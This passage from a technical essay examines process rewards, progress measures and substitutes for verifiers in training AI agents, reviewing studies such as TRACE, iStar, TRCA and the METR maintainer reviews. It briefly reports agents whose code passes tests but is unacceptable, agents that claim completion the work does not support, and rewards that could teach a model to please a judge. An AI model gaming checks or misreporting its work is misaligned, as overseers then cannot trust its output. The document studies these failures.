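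AgentPRM differs from the process value model in both its progress term and its labels, which come from generalized advantage estimation, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of progress. Xi and colleagues report that removing the progress term lowered performance on the agent tasks, so the labels do not explain the whole lead. But at test time the search ranks steps by predicted action value alone, so any benefit from the progress term must come from training a better network. Setlur and colleagues, by contrast, also added progress to the score that guided the search.

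Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with Math-Shepherd-style labels, which are 1 if any of 16 continuations sampled after a step succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the policy succeeds 30 percent of the time from a state, at least one of 16 continuations succeeds with a probability of 99.7 percent, so the state almost always gets the same label as one with a 90 percent success rate. In effect, the labels measure the success of a best-of-16 prover, which is too strong to distinguish such states. On WebShop, these labels led to a score of 70.5, compared with 76.0 for AgentPRM's labels, and required 1.9 times as many sampled tokens. On BabyAI, they led to a score of 88.3, compared with 89.8 for AgentPRM's, and required 2.8 times as many.

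Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, using rewards from the reward models. Performance improved more steadily with AgentPRM than with the other reward models. This is limited evidence for using progress in training, because the test covered one model and two small environments.

### How far the identity goes

A useful progress measure need not be a value function. Klassen describes a grid in which an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Using the number of subgoals reached as the potential would give equal credit for a flag one square away and a flag on the far side of the grid. Ng, Harada and Russell's potential instead estimates the steps remaining, by multiplying roughly the share of subgoals still ahead by an estimate of the steps needed for the whole task. They also tried a more finely tuned estimate. Each refinement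 brings the potential closer to V\*, and its changes closer to the amount by which each step helped.

That amount depends on which policy continues from there. Writing the report adds 0.10 for the weak policy but nothing for one that never makes careless last-minute changes. A progress score that is accurate for one policy can therefore be wrong for another, and a PRM trained on an early version of an agent may become inaccurate as the agent improves.

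The amount of progress also depends on the final reward. If the reward subtracted 0.01 for each turn, a needless rerun of the tests would count as −0.01 instead of 0. If the verifier also checked whether the report explained the repair, a policy that often wrote poor reports would make more progress by writing a good one. Progress in this sense is a change in expected outcome under a stated policy and final reward. If nothing can check the final result, the value function has no outcome to predict until someone supplies another standard.

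## What does progress mean when nothing can check the result?

An engineer without a verifier might hope to reward progress instead. A research agent could earn something for each useful experiment, even if no program can tell whether its final paper is any good. But anyone who defines such a reward has also decided, perhaps without noticing, what counts as good finished work. The argument runs as follows:

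1. The value of a state, V(s), is an expected final reward.
2. An expectation needs something to average. If nobody has defined a final reward, V(s) is undefined, and so is its change from one step to the next.
3. An engineer can instead score states directly, by any rule Φ, and pay the agent for each change in the score. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel and an attempt earns Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
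4. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so the attempt with the highest-scoring last state earns the most. In effect, Φ(s_T) is now the final reward.
5. Choosing a measure of progress therefore means choosing a standard for the result.

Suppose the project with the bug has no tests, and an engineer rewards the agent for increases in a tidiness score. One attempt raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90 but leaves the bug in place, and its reward is +0.50. Another fixes the bug with one ugly line that lowers the score to 0.38, and its reward is −0.02. The engineer meant tidiness to be a sign of progress, but rewarding it makes it the agent's goal.

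Step 3 covers only rewards that equal the change in score from one state to the next. The bicycle program's rewards did not, so it could collect reward by riding in circles. Rewards that don't meet this condition rank whole trajectories instead of final states. That ranking is still a standard, though rarely one that anybody would choose on purpose. The argument is also about which behavior the rewards favor, and a training algorithm may fail to find that behavior.

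The standard can come from a supervisor who will read the finished report and accept or reject it. It doesn't have to be a program or a formula.

### Can steps be judged on their own merits?

The best objection to this argument is that a step can be right or wrong by itself. A teacher who doesn't know where an algebra solution is heading can still see that one line doesn't follow from the line above. If all tasks were like this, engineers could reward sound steps without checking the result.

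The strongest evidence for this view comes from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a process reward model (PRM) on about 800,000 human labels, which marked steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, picking the highest-scoring of 100 solutions gave the right answer 72.9 percent of the time. An outcome reward model reached 63.8 percent, despite training on about ten times as much data.

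The labelers judged more than correctness. Their instructions defined a neutral step as one that was reasonable, correct and easy to check, and a positive step as one that also moved toward the solution. They could see the correct final answer while they worked. In the first phase, each solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there were no positive steps. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress towards a solution".

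In the second phase, 74.1 percent of the labeled steps were correct, but only 13.2 percent of the solutions ended in the right answer. Lightman and colleagues deliberately picked convincing solutions with wrong answers, and labelers stopped at the first mistake. The figures therefore show that a solution can start well and then go wrong, but not how often a series of correct steps makes no progress toward the answer.

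The scoring rule multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, so it can favor a solution that makes less progress. If each step is 98 percent likely to be correct, a solution with 20 steps scores 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67 and one with two steps scores 0.96. A blank page would score 1 because it contains no mistakes. This did no harm in the experiments, since the PRM compared finished solutions that each gave an answer. The best-performing version of the rule counted neutral steps as positive, so it ignored progress.

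The objection therefore holds where the task defines a finished result and correct steps guarantee that the result is right. A math problem specifies the quantity to find, and a complete solution without errors will contain it. A bug-fixing agent, by contrast, could open every file and summarize each one accurately without changing a line of code. An engineer could also require steps to be relevant, but would then have to specify the result they should be relevant to.

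For some tasks, the only goal is to follow a sound procedure. A safety inspection is complete when the inspector has properly checked every item on a list, whatever the results. Scoring each step works here because the list is the standard for the whole inspection.

### Missing, costly, late and disputed standards

Few of the tasks that people assign have no standard at all. One example is a request to "improve" a report when nobody has decided who will read it or why. More data would not help an engineer estimate the value of a half-improved report, because there is no outcome to predict. Usually a standard exists but is hard to use, which causes a different problem:

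| Standard | What happens to the value function |
|---|---|
| missing | it is undefined |
| costly | it is defined, but engineers have few final rewards from which to estimate it |
| late | it is defined, but the rewards that arrive describe an older policy |
| disputed | each judge has a different one |

If two judges would give rewards R₁ and R₂, there are two value functions, V₁ and V₂, and a step can raise one while lowering the other. An engineer can train on the average of the two rewards, whose value function is (V₁ + V₂)/2, but is then choosing to weight the judges equally. Adding judges helps if the disagreement is random, since the errors average out. If the judges use different criteria, adding more only gives a more precise estimate of how much they disagree.

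### An open research question

In open-ended research, someone has to decide what to test and what evidence would settle the question. A program can check that the code runs and that the reported numbers match the logs, but only people who know the field can judge whether the finding is sound and worthwhile. Its full importance may not be clear for years.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions best, then reviewed the agents' papers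 as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faults in their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code to reproduce their results. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. They objected that the agents had relied on hand-picked or artificial data and drawn conclusions that the experiments did not support. (Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which a program could have caught.)

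This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. But a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems when it worked on the second question. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them, so the gap between sound engineering and good research did not come from cheating.

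Reviewers often disagree about papers closer to the acceptance threshold. In both 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun. A single acceptance is therefore a noisy reward, as well as an expensive one.

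Progress in research is also uneven, because finding a dead end can be useful. Suppose a researcher has time to develop only one of two approaches. The first has a 60 percent chance of working and the second has a 50 percent chance. Developing the first immediately gives a 0.60 chance of success. If a quick and reliable test can show whether the first approach works, the researcher can switch when it doesn't, which raises the chance of success by 0.20, to 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80. If the test rules out the first approach, the estimated chance of success drops from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the test has kept the researcher from spending all the available time on an approach that would not have worked.

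A bad test reverses this. If the experiment is too small to detect an approach that works, the result is always negative, so the researcher always switches and succeeds with a probability of 0.50, which is worse than not testing at all. In both cases, the log would contain an experiment, a negative result and a change of plan. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. Kirgis and colleagues thought that both agents had given up reasonable hypotheses after underpowered tests, so counting each rejected hypothesis as progress would have rewarded the mistake.

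The agents had a chance to reconsider, because an AI reviewer read their drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they never started again with a new approach. The experiment also couldn't establish how well the AI reviewer judged papers, since none of the papers it reviewed deserved to be accepted.

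### Restructuring a codebase

Developers restructure a codebase to make it easier to change later, without altering what the program does. The people who maintain the code are the natural judges of the restructuring. They can review it when it is finished, but they find out how well it works only when they next add something.

Tests are useful here for catching damage, but they measure progress poorly. Suppose a project has 100 tests, all passing, and an agent splits an overgrown function in two. Sixty tests fail until the agent has updated every part of the program that used the old function. The share of passing tests falls from 1.00 to 0.40, then returns to 1.00. An agent rewarded for changes in that share would receive a total reward of 0, the same as for doing nothing. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial attempts would probably discard the restructuring halfway through.

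METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automatic tests with human review. The tasks were mostly repairs and additions rather than restructurings, but the reviewers also judged whether a project should accept the code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. Researchers reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept without further work. They estimated that the four passing attempts would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation.

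The later comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was larger and used the projects' own maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem.

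To make that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which ones they were. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34 percent, for example, would become 50 percent. After the adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. Disagreement between people explains only part of the 32 percent rejection rate for human patches, because the maintainers also could not run their usual automatic checks and were looking at old issues.

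The maintainers also rated each patch's progress toward being acceptable, from 0 to 100 percent. The human patches averaged about 90 percent, and around 85 percent of them scored at least 80. These ratings therefore matched the projects' earlier decisions better than the maintainers' own accept-or-reject decisions did. But the ratings had meaning only because the maintainers had an acceptable patch in mind. When METR counted every patch rated above 80 percent as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

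These results don't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had only one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of models have come out since. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when coding agents build other agents, including code that only looked complete and claims of completion that the work did not support.

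A more recent result covers newer models but is less informative. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about a simulated software company, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63 percent of the tests but completed fewer than 8 percent of their assignments. Much of that difference could arise if completing an assignment requires passing all of its tests. An agent with a 0.63 probability of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only about 10 percent of the time.

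A project's decision to accept code is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents had written for slow software and found no association between including a test and having the fix accepted. In most of the accepted fixes, the added tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that anything had improved. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) started from the hypothesis that acceptance and rejection do not reliably reflect an agent's ability unless researchers also look at the review discussion.

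The problems caused by bad structure appear later still. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, an article by the chief executive of Hypersequent, summarizes an experiment in which agents had to keep extending their own code as the requirements changed. The code became more verbose in 89.8 percent of the runs. In 80 percent, more of its complexity ended up in functions that were already too complex. Researchers can also track how long real code survives after a project accepts it. But *survival* can mean several things, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the conclusion depends on how researchers measure it.

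### Advice that takes months to judge

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent whether to open a second branch, and after a long conversation the agent advises against it. An accountant could check the figures the same day. The owner could say immediately whether the advice was clear, and a year later whether they were glad they followed it. But if the owner follows the advice, nobody will see how the second branch would have done, because nobody can go back to the day of the conversation and try the other answer.

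These judges may also apply different standards. Suppose the agent asks how many evenings the owner is willing to work. The question may add nothing if the standard is profit, but it may be the most useful turn in the conversation if the standard is whether the owner is content with the decision. The owner's answer could also show that the agent's earlier sales forecasts were irrelevant, so they would have to revisit earlier steps before making progress.

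Even if everyone agreed on profit as the measure, luck would hide much of the difference between good advice and bad. Suppose one version of the agent gives advice that works out for 70 percent of its clients, and another's does for 60 percent. Each version would need about 180 clients for the difference to equal two standard errors, and each client's result would take a year to arrive. By then the developers would probably have replaced both versions.

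## What is used in place of a verifier, and how well does it work?

A developer who can't wait a year to learn whether a client's new shop made money needs a score the same day. Researchers have built such scores from demonstrations, known answers, rubrics, preferences between whole attempts, and other language models' judgments. Each source has its own standard for the finished result, which is usually implicit.

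Most of the experiments used tasks that also have an automatic check, so the substitute can be graded against it. These experiments do not test how well the substitute would work where no check exists.

### Closeness to completion

Robotics researchers often have no program that can tell whether a robot has folded a shirt, but they may have recordings of successful attempts. If a recording has T steps, they can label each step t with the fraction of steps completed, t/T, or the number remaining, T − t, and then train a model to predict that label from the camera image.

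The two labels can give different credit. Suppose half of the recorded bug repairs open the wrong file and take six turns, while the other half go straight to the faulty function and take five. If both routes lead to the same state once the agent finds the function, the average labels are:

| State | Share completed | Turns remaining |
|---|---|---|
| after reading the error | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| after opening the wrong file | 0.33 | 4 |
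| after finding the faulty function | 0.45 | 3 |

Opening the wrong file counts as 0.15 of progress when progress is measured by share completed. The turns-remaining measure gives it a net loss of 0.5, because it uses a full turn and brings the agent only half a turn closer to the end. Going straight to the function also uses one turn but brings the agent 1.5 turns closer, a net gain of 0.5. If each turn has a reward of −1, the negative of the turns remaining is the value function of whoever made the recordings. The share completed is harder to interpret because a detour also changes the total number of turns.

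Both labels measure progress against the end of a successful recording. A model trained only on successes has no examples of an agent confidently reporting a repair that doesn't work, so it may score such a repair as nearly complete.

Generative Value Learning, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2024, asks a general vision-language model how complete a task is in each frame of a video. The model doesn't need to be trained for the task. The method shuffles the frames first, because a model that sees them in order tends to return steadily rising numbers.

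*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several newer robot reward models. In one test, each model had to pick which of two videos showed more progress on the same instruction. Another test measured value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's progress scores and the order of the steps in time.

| Method | Robot training data | Correct choices (%) | VOC |
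|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | none | 87.4 | 0.966 |
| RoboReward-8B | about 45,000 episodes | 81.4 | 0.877 |
| Robometer-4B | about 1 million comparisons | 78.8 | 0.780 |
| TOPReward | none | 74.7 | 0.565 |

LLM-as-a-Verifier used a general model with 35 billion parameters, so its lead over the two trained models, which have 8 and 4 billion, may partly reflect size. The way a score is read from a model also matters a great deal. TOPReward used a model from the same Qwen 3.6 family, but its score was the probability the model gave to the answer "true". That probability often reached 1.0 almost immediately, and after that it couldn't reflect further progress or a later failure.

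VOC is a weak test of progress, because a program that just counted turns would score a perfect 1.0. The true chances of success after each turn of the successful bug repair were 0.50, 0.40, 0.70, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. They have a VOC of only about 0.93, because opening the wrong file lowered the chance from 0.50 to 0.40. The choice between two videos is a more informative test, since you can't tell from the number of steps alone which robot got further.

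Kwok and colleagues also trained a robot policy on one simulated task, adding the predicted progress ρₜ to the environment's own reward at each step:

rₜ = rₜ(environment) + λρₜ

Over five training runs, the final success rate averaged 0.76 with the progress score, compared with 0.69 without it. The policy also needed about 1.8 times fewer environment steps to reach the same intermediate success rates. But like action-value rewards, this formula rewards the level of progress instead of the change in progress, so a robot that waits near the end of the task keeps collecting λρₜ. This did no visible harm in the experiment, though it could with a larger λ or a longer time limit.

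Measuring progress by closeness to completion should work best when good attempts resemble each other and a finished task is easy to recognize. Research has neither property, and recordings of successful projects would give a model little basis for recognizing a useful dead end.

### Likelihood of a known answer

When engineers know the correct answer to a question, they can measure how much easier each tool call makes it to predict. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did this for search agents. They took a frozen copy of the model from before training and, after every tool call, computed the probability it gave to the correct answer. The average log-probability per token is ℓₖ after k calls. They turned it into a remaining gap, dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε, where ε is a small constant, and defined the value of a state as:

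V(Sₖ) = log( d₀ / dₖ )

The credit for the next call is the change in this value:

δₖ = V(Sₖ₊₁) − V(Sₖ) = log( dₖ / dₖ₊₁ )

Suppose an agent has to find the name of an engineer, and the gap starts at 5.0.

| Tool call | Gap after the call | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| searches for the engineer's employer | 4.0 | +0.22 |
| opens the page that names the engineer | 0.5 | +2.08 |
| repeats an earlier search | 0.5 | 0 |
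| opens a misleading page | 1.0 | −0.69 |

The credits add up to log(5.0/1.0) = 1.61, so repeated searches can't raise the total. Because the credit is based on a ratio, equal proportional reductions earn equal credit. Cutting the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while cutting it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02.

A search often helps only because the agent later opens one of the results. TRACE therefore averages the credits of the current call and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In the example, this raises the search's credit from 0.22 to 0.77. (TRACE also adds part of the final result to the last few turns, which the example leaves out.) The averaged credits no longer have a total that depends only on the start and end, so the protection against repeated calls is only approximate. The final update combines one-fifth of this credit with GRPO's credit for the whole attempt.

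Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on artificial questions that require evidence from several documents. GRPO and TRACE used the same models, questions, search tools and final reward. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | 4B, GRPO | 4B, TRACE | 30B, GRPO | 30B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| BrowseComp | 5.1 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
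| GAIA | 38.8 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 44.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 45.0 |
| Average | 29.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

This comparison is cleaner than many of those for finer credit assignment, because Tao and colleagues ran GRPO themselves under the same conditions. TRACE scored highest on every benchmark at both sizes. GiGPO averaged 26.5 and 29.7 percent, below GRPO, which fits Yin and colleagues' finding that GiGPO can harm search agents.

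The way credit was computed also affected the score. With the 4B model on BrowseComp-Plus, GRPO scored 30.0, credit based on simple changes in log-probability scored 32.4, and credit based on the log-ratio scored 35.5. Looking too many calls ahead lowered the score to 28.9. These tests appear to be single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

TRACE scores steps against a reference answer, which it needs for every training question, and an exact-match check still decides the final reward. TRACE can therefore produce step scores when a verifier exists, but it offers little help when nobody knows what a correct result looks like.

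The method should also work less well for long answers, a limit that Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose finding the fault in a program raises the log-probability of ten tokens in the reference patch by 3 each. If the patch has 400 tokens, the average rises by only 0.075. If the answer were a five-token name and each token rose by 3, the average would rise by the full 3. The log-ratio offsets some of this dilution if the other tokens in the patch were already predictable. But correct patches can use different variable names or change different files, so an agent working toward one that differs from the reference may make the reference harder to predict.

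### Rubrics

Some tasks have no single correct answer, but an expert can still list what a good result should include. For advice on opening a second shop, the list might require a check of cash reserves (weight 3), an estimate of rent (weight 2) and a statement of the main uncertainty (weight 1). A judge marks each criterion cⱼ as 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

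Advice gets a score of (3 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.67 if it checks reserves and states the uncertainty but ignores rent. Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal et al.) uses criteria written for each task in this way to train models where no program can verify the result. The score reflects only the listed criteria and their weights, so if no criterion covers arithmetic, advice based on a badly wrong profit forecast can still get full marks.

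To train an agent, engineers also have to decide which steps contributed to the score. *DRACO* (2026) prompts a language model to identify the steps that caused each pass or fail, counting a step as relevant if changing or removing it would have altered the verdict. This is the right criterion, but the model applies it by reading one attempt, without rerunning anything. In the terms of Zhang's survey of credit assignment, this is a simulation of the alternative.

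The judge must name at least one step for every pass or fail, even if the agent failed by never doing something. For example, if the agent never checked the shop's cash reserves, the judge can name the last step by which it should have checked. Training can then penalize that step, but the choice of step depends partly on the judge's instructions.

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the change that each action causes, using three kinds of criteria. Evidence criteria reward useful information, execution criteria reward completed parts of the task, and invalidity criteria penalize commands that the environment can't run. A language model writes the criteria for each type of task before training. During training, the software uses the environment's feedback to check whether an action meets them, without calling a judge.

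TRCA computes two rewards from the same criteria. The foundational reward adds up the criteria an action meets, even if an earlier action already met them, and subtracts any penalties. The breakthrough reward counts only criteria that the attempt hasn't met before. It comes from a potential:

Φₜ = (r_E / M_E) × evidence criteria met so far + (r_X / M_X) × execution criteria met so far

r_E and r_X are the total rewards available for the two kinds of criteria, and M_E and M_X are the numbers of criteria on each list. The breakthrough reward is Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁, and the final step reward mixes the two:

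rₜ = (1 − λ) × foundational + λ × breakthrough

Suppose the bug repair has two evidence criteria, seeing the error message and finding the faulty function, and two execution criteria, changing that function and running the tests. If r_E and r_X are both 1, each criterion is worth 0.5. Opening the wrong file earns no reward, which is closer to its true advantage than the +0.5 that GRPO assigns. Running the tests again earns another 0.5 in foundational reward but no breakthrough reward, so λ determines how much reward the repetition earns.

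A botched edit followed by a test run also meets all four criteria. The final result still counts against it if some attempts in the group succeed, but if they all fail, TRCA sets the credit for each whole attempt to zero and training relies on the criteria alone.

GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, and such groups are common early in training. In a sample of attempts by an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5 percent failed, and 85.6 percent of the training groups contained no success. Human annotators and a language-model judge found a useful signal, such as a valid command or measurable progress, in 72.2 percent of the actions in failed attempts. That figure includes actions that did little more than execute correctly, so the share that moved the agent closer to success may be lower.

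With Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop, TRCA scored 6.0 to 12.6 percent higher than the methods it was compared with. With Qwen2.5-3B on seven sets of search questions, its average gain was 1.9 to 18.3 percent. On ALFWorld's cleaning tasks, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 92.5 percent with TRCA and 97.6 percent with HCAPO, which uses hindsight scores.

A list of criteria written in advance suits ALFWorld, which has six kinds of task. Writing one for open-ended research would be much harder, because the useful experiments may depend on earlier results. Criteria can also depend on each other. A precise error estimate adds little if the experiment measured the wrong thing, but a simple weighted sum still gives the estimate full credit.

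### Preferences between whole attempts

A person may not be able to score a conversation but may still know which of two conversations went better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such preferences into scores. It gives the probability that attempt τ₁ wins over attempt τ₂ as:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) )

The function σ converts any difference in score to a number between 0 and 1. An equal pair gives 0.5.

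Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use this model to get step rewards without step labels. The derivation of their method, iStar, starts with a policy π_old and looks for a new policy that earns a high R without moving too far from the old one. If β sets the penalty for moving away, and the environment is deterministic, the best new policy gives attempt τ the probability:

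π\*(τ) = π_old(τ) · exp( R(τ)/β ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

R(τ) = β log( π\*(τ) / π_old(τ) ) + β log Z

All attempts at the same task share the same Z, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. Engineers can therefore train a model π_φ directly on pairs of better and worse attempts, τ⁺ and τ⁻, by minimizing:

−log σ( β log[ π_φ(τ⁺)/π_old(τ⁺) ] − β log[ π_φ(τ⁻)/π_old(τ⁻) ] )

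This is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on preferences. The probability of an attempt is the product of its action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's replies. The replies cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum with one term per action:

rₜ = β log( π_φ(aₜ | history) / π_old(aₜ | history) )

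iStar uses each term as a step reward. An action earns a positive reward if the preference-trained model considers it more likely than the old policy did.

Unlike SPA-RL's estimator, iStar can't simply put all the credit on the last turn, because the probabilities of all possible actions in a state must add up to 1. If the agent always writes a report at turn 6, both models give that action a probability near 1, so its reward is close to zero.

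In the bug example, the policy opens the wrong file half the time, but in only 40 percent of successful attempts. If π_φ learned to match the successful attempts, with β = 0.05, opening the wrong file would get a reward of 0.05 × log(0.40/0.50) = −0.011 and opening the right one would get 0.05 × log(0.60/0.50) = +0.009. The ratio inside the logarithm is the same one that appears in hindsight credit assignment. iStar rescales the step rewards across a group of attempts, so their small size doesn't matter, and adds them to GRPO's credit for the whole attempt.

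iStar did well on two tasks with automatic checks when Liu and colleagues combined it with RLOO, a method like GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. On WebShop, the combination averaged 86.5 percent success over three training runs, compared with 77.4 percent for RLOO alone and 84.1 percent for GiGPO. On VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible, it averaged 91.7 percent, compared with 86.3 percent for RLOO alone and 85.9 percent for GiGPO. The 2.4-point lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 2.8 and 3.9 points.

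The weight on the step rewards needed tuning. In single runs on WebShop, the success rate was 79.7 percent with a weight of 0.5, 89.1 percent with a weight of 1, and 78.1 percent with a weight of 2.

SOTOPIA is a set of simulated social situations in which two agents with private goals negotiate, cooperate or try to persuade each other. It has no verifier, so GPT-4o scores how well each agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. iStar treats conversations that score above 6 as the better ones in its training pairs. GiGPO doesn't work on SOTOPIA because the same state almost never occurs twice. The table gives the average scores in hard situations.

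| Model | Partner | GRPO | GRPO with iStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | itself | 6.97 | 7.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 6.42 | 6.76 |
| Llama3.1-8B | itself | 7.92 | 8.06 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 6.68 | 7.16 |

Liu and colleagues report gains of 14 and 48 percent for Llama, but the actual gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2 and 7 percent. Qwen's gain of 0.14 is smaller than the variation between its training runs. Llama's gain of 0.48 is harder to dismiss as chance.

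Even the larger gain may not mean that the agents became better negotiators, because GPT-4o's scores were used both to sort the training conversations and to grade the trained agents. Any bias in those scores toward certain phrasing would count as skill. In hard conversations with itself, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 8.06, compared with 7.21 for GPT-5. Training could have improved its negotiating or taught it what GPT-4o scores highly. Ratings by people who hadn't seen GPT-4o's scores would help separate the two explanations.

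iStar's standard is whatever decides which attempt is better. Its step rewards should fail when that decision depends on something other than the agent's choices, such as a generous partner. They also need attempts on both sides of the cutoff. If every conversation scores below 6, there are no pairs to learn from, and if all score above 6, the pairs can't distinguish a 7 from a 10.

### A language model as judge

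Engineers can also ask a language model to score the work at each step. In the simplest version, the model reads the attempt so far and scores it by its own judgment. Jiang and Ferraro argue that such scores are inconsistent. The model may overlook a faulty step because the final answer is right, or penalize a sound step for a harmless syntax error.

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) narrows the judge's task by giving it a scoring guide for each type of subgoal. To write the guides, Jiang and Ferraro split past attempts into subgoals and group the similar subgoals together. During training, a smaller model matches each new subgoal to a guide, and GPT-5-mini scores it from 0 to 3. One guide covers conclusions drawn from mathematical bounds. Under this guide, if a whole number c must be below 44.75 and the agent never states that c is at most 44, the subgoal scores 2 instead of 3.

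Jiang and Ferraro started with 418 groups for mathematics and 472 for tool use. They regrouped the attempts every 1,000 training steps to keep the guides current as the agent's behavior changed. The matching model chose the right guide for 98.6 percent of held-out examples, but this figure doesn't measure whether GPT-5-mini then gave the right score.

Qwen3-4B's average score over eight attempts at the 2025 AIME rose from 43.3 to 63.3 percent after training with SCRIBE, a gain of six of the 30 problems. The baseline is the untrained model, so the gain includes everything the model learned from reinforcement learning. The reward also gave the final answer a weight of 0.7 and the judge's scores only 0.3. The result therefore can't show how well the judge would work without a verifier.

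Kwok and colleagues address another weakness of judges, which is that they often give different attempts the same mark. If a judge is 60 percent sure that one attempt deserves 5 and 40 percent sure that it deserves 4, it outputs 5. It also outputs 5 for an attempt where the split is 90 to 10. LLM-as-a-Verifier uses the average mark instead, so the scores are 4.6 and 4.9. The full formula also averages over C criteria and K repeated evaluations:

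R(τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | c, τ) · φ(v_g)

p(v_g | c, τ) is the probability of mark v_g, and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. For coding tasks, the criteria are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form and whether the logs are free of errors.

In one example, two agents sped up a slow database query, but only one checked that the new query returned the same data. An ordinary judge using a five-point scale gave the two attempts equal scores in 88 of 100 evaluations and preferred the correct one in the other 12. With average marks on a 20-point scale, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and lower 23 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have given the ordinary judge about 56 correct choices, so the improvement is about 21 choices, smaller than the increase from 12 to 77 suggests.

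On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a single evaluation chose correctly 74.7 percent of the time, and averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy to 77.5 percent. Accuracy was 78.3 percent with all three criteria and 75.2 to 76.4 percent with only one.

Kwok and colleagues then used the scores to choose one of several finished attempts at each task, and graded the attempts afterward with hidden tests. "Best possible" is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt passed.

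| Benchmark | Average attempt (%) | Chosen attempt (%) | Best possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

The judge thus achieved about 38 percent of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench attempts came from three models, the best of which scored 76.8 percent alone, so the gain over using that model was 1.4 points, or seven of 500 tasks. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, while all the Terminal-Bench attempts came from the newer GPT-5.5, so a judge can be older than the agent and still be useful. On MedAgentBench, which simulates work with medical records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the success rate from 70.2 to 73.3 percent.

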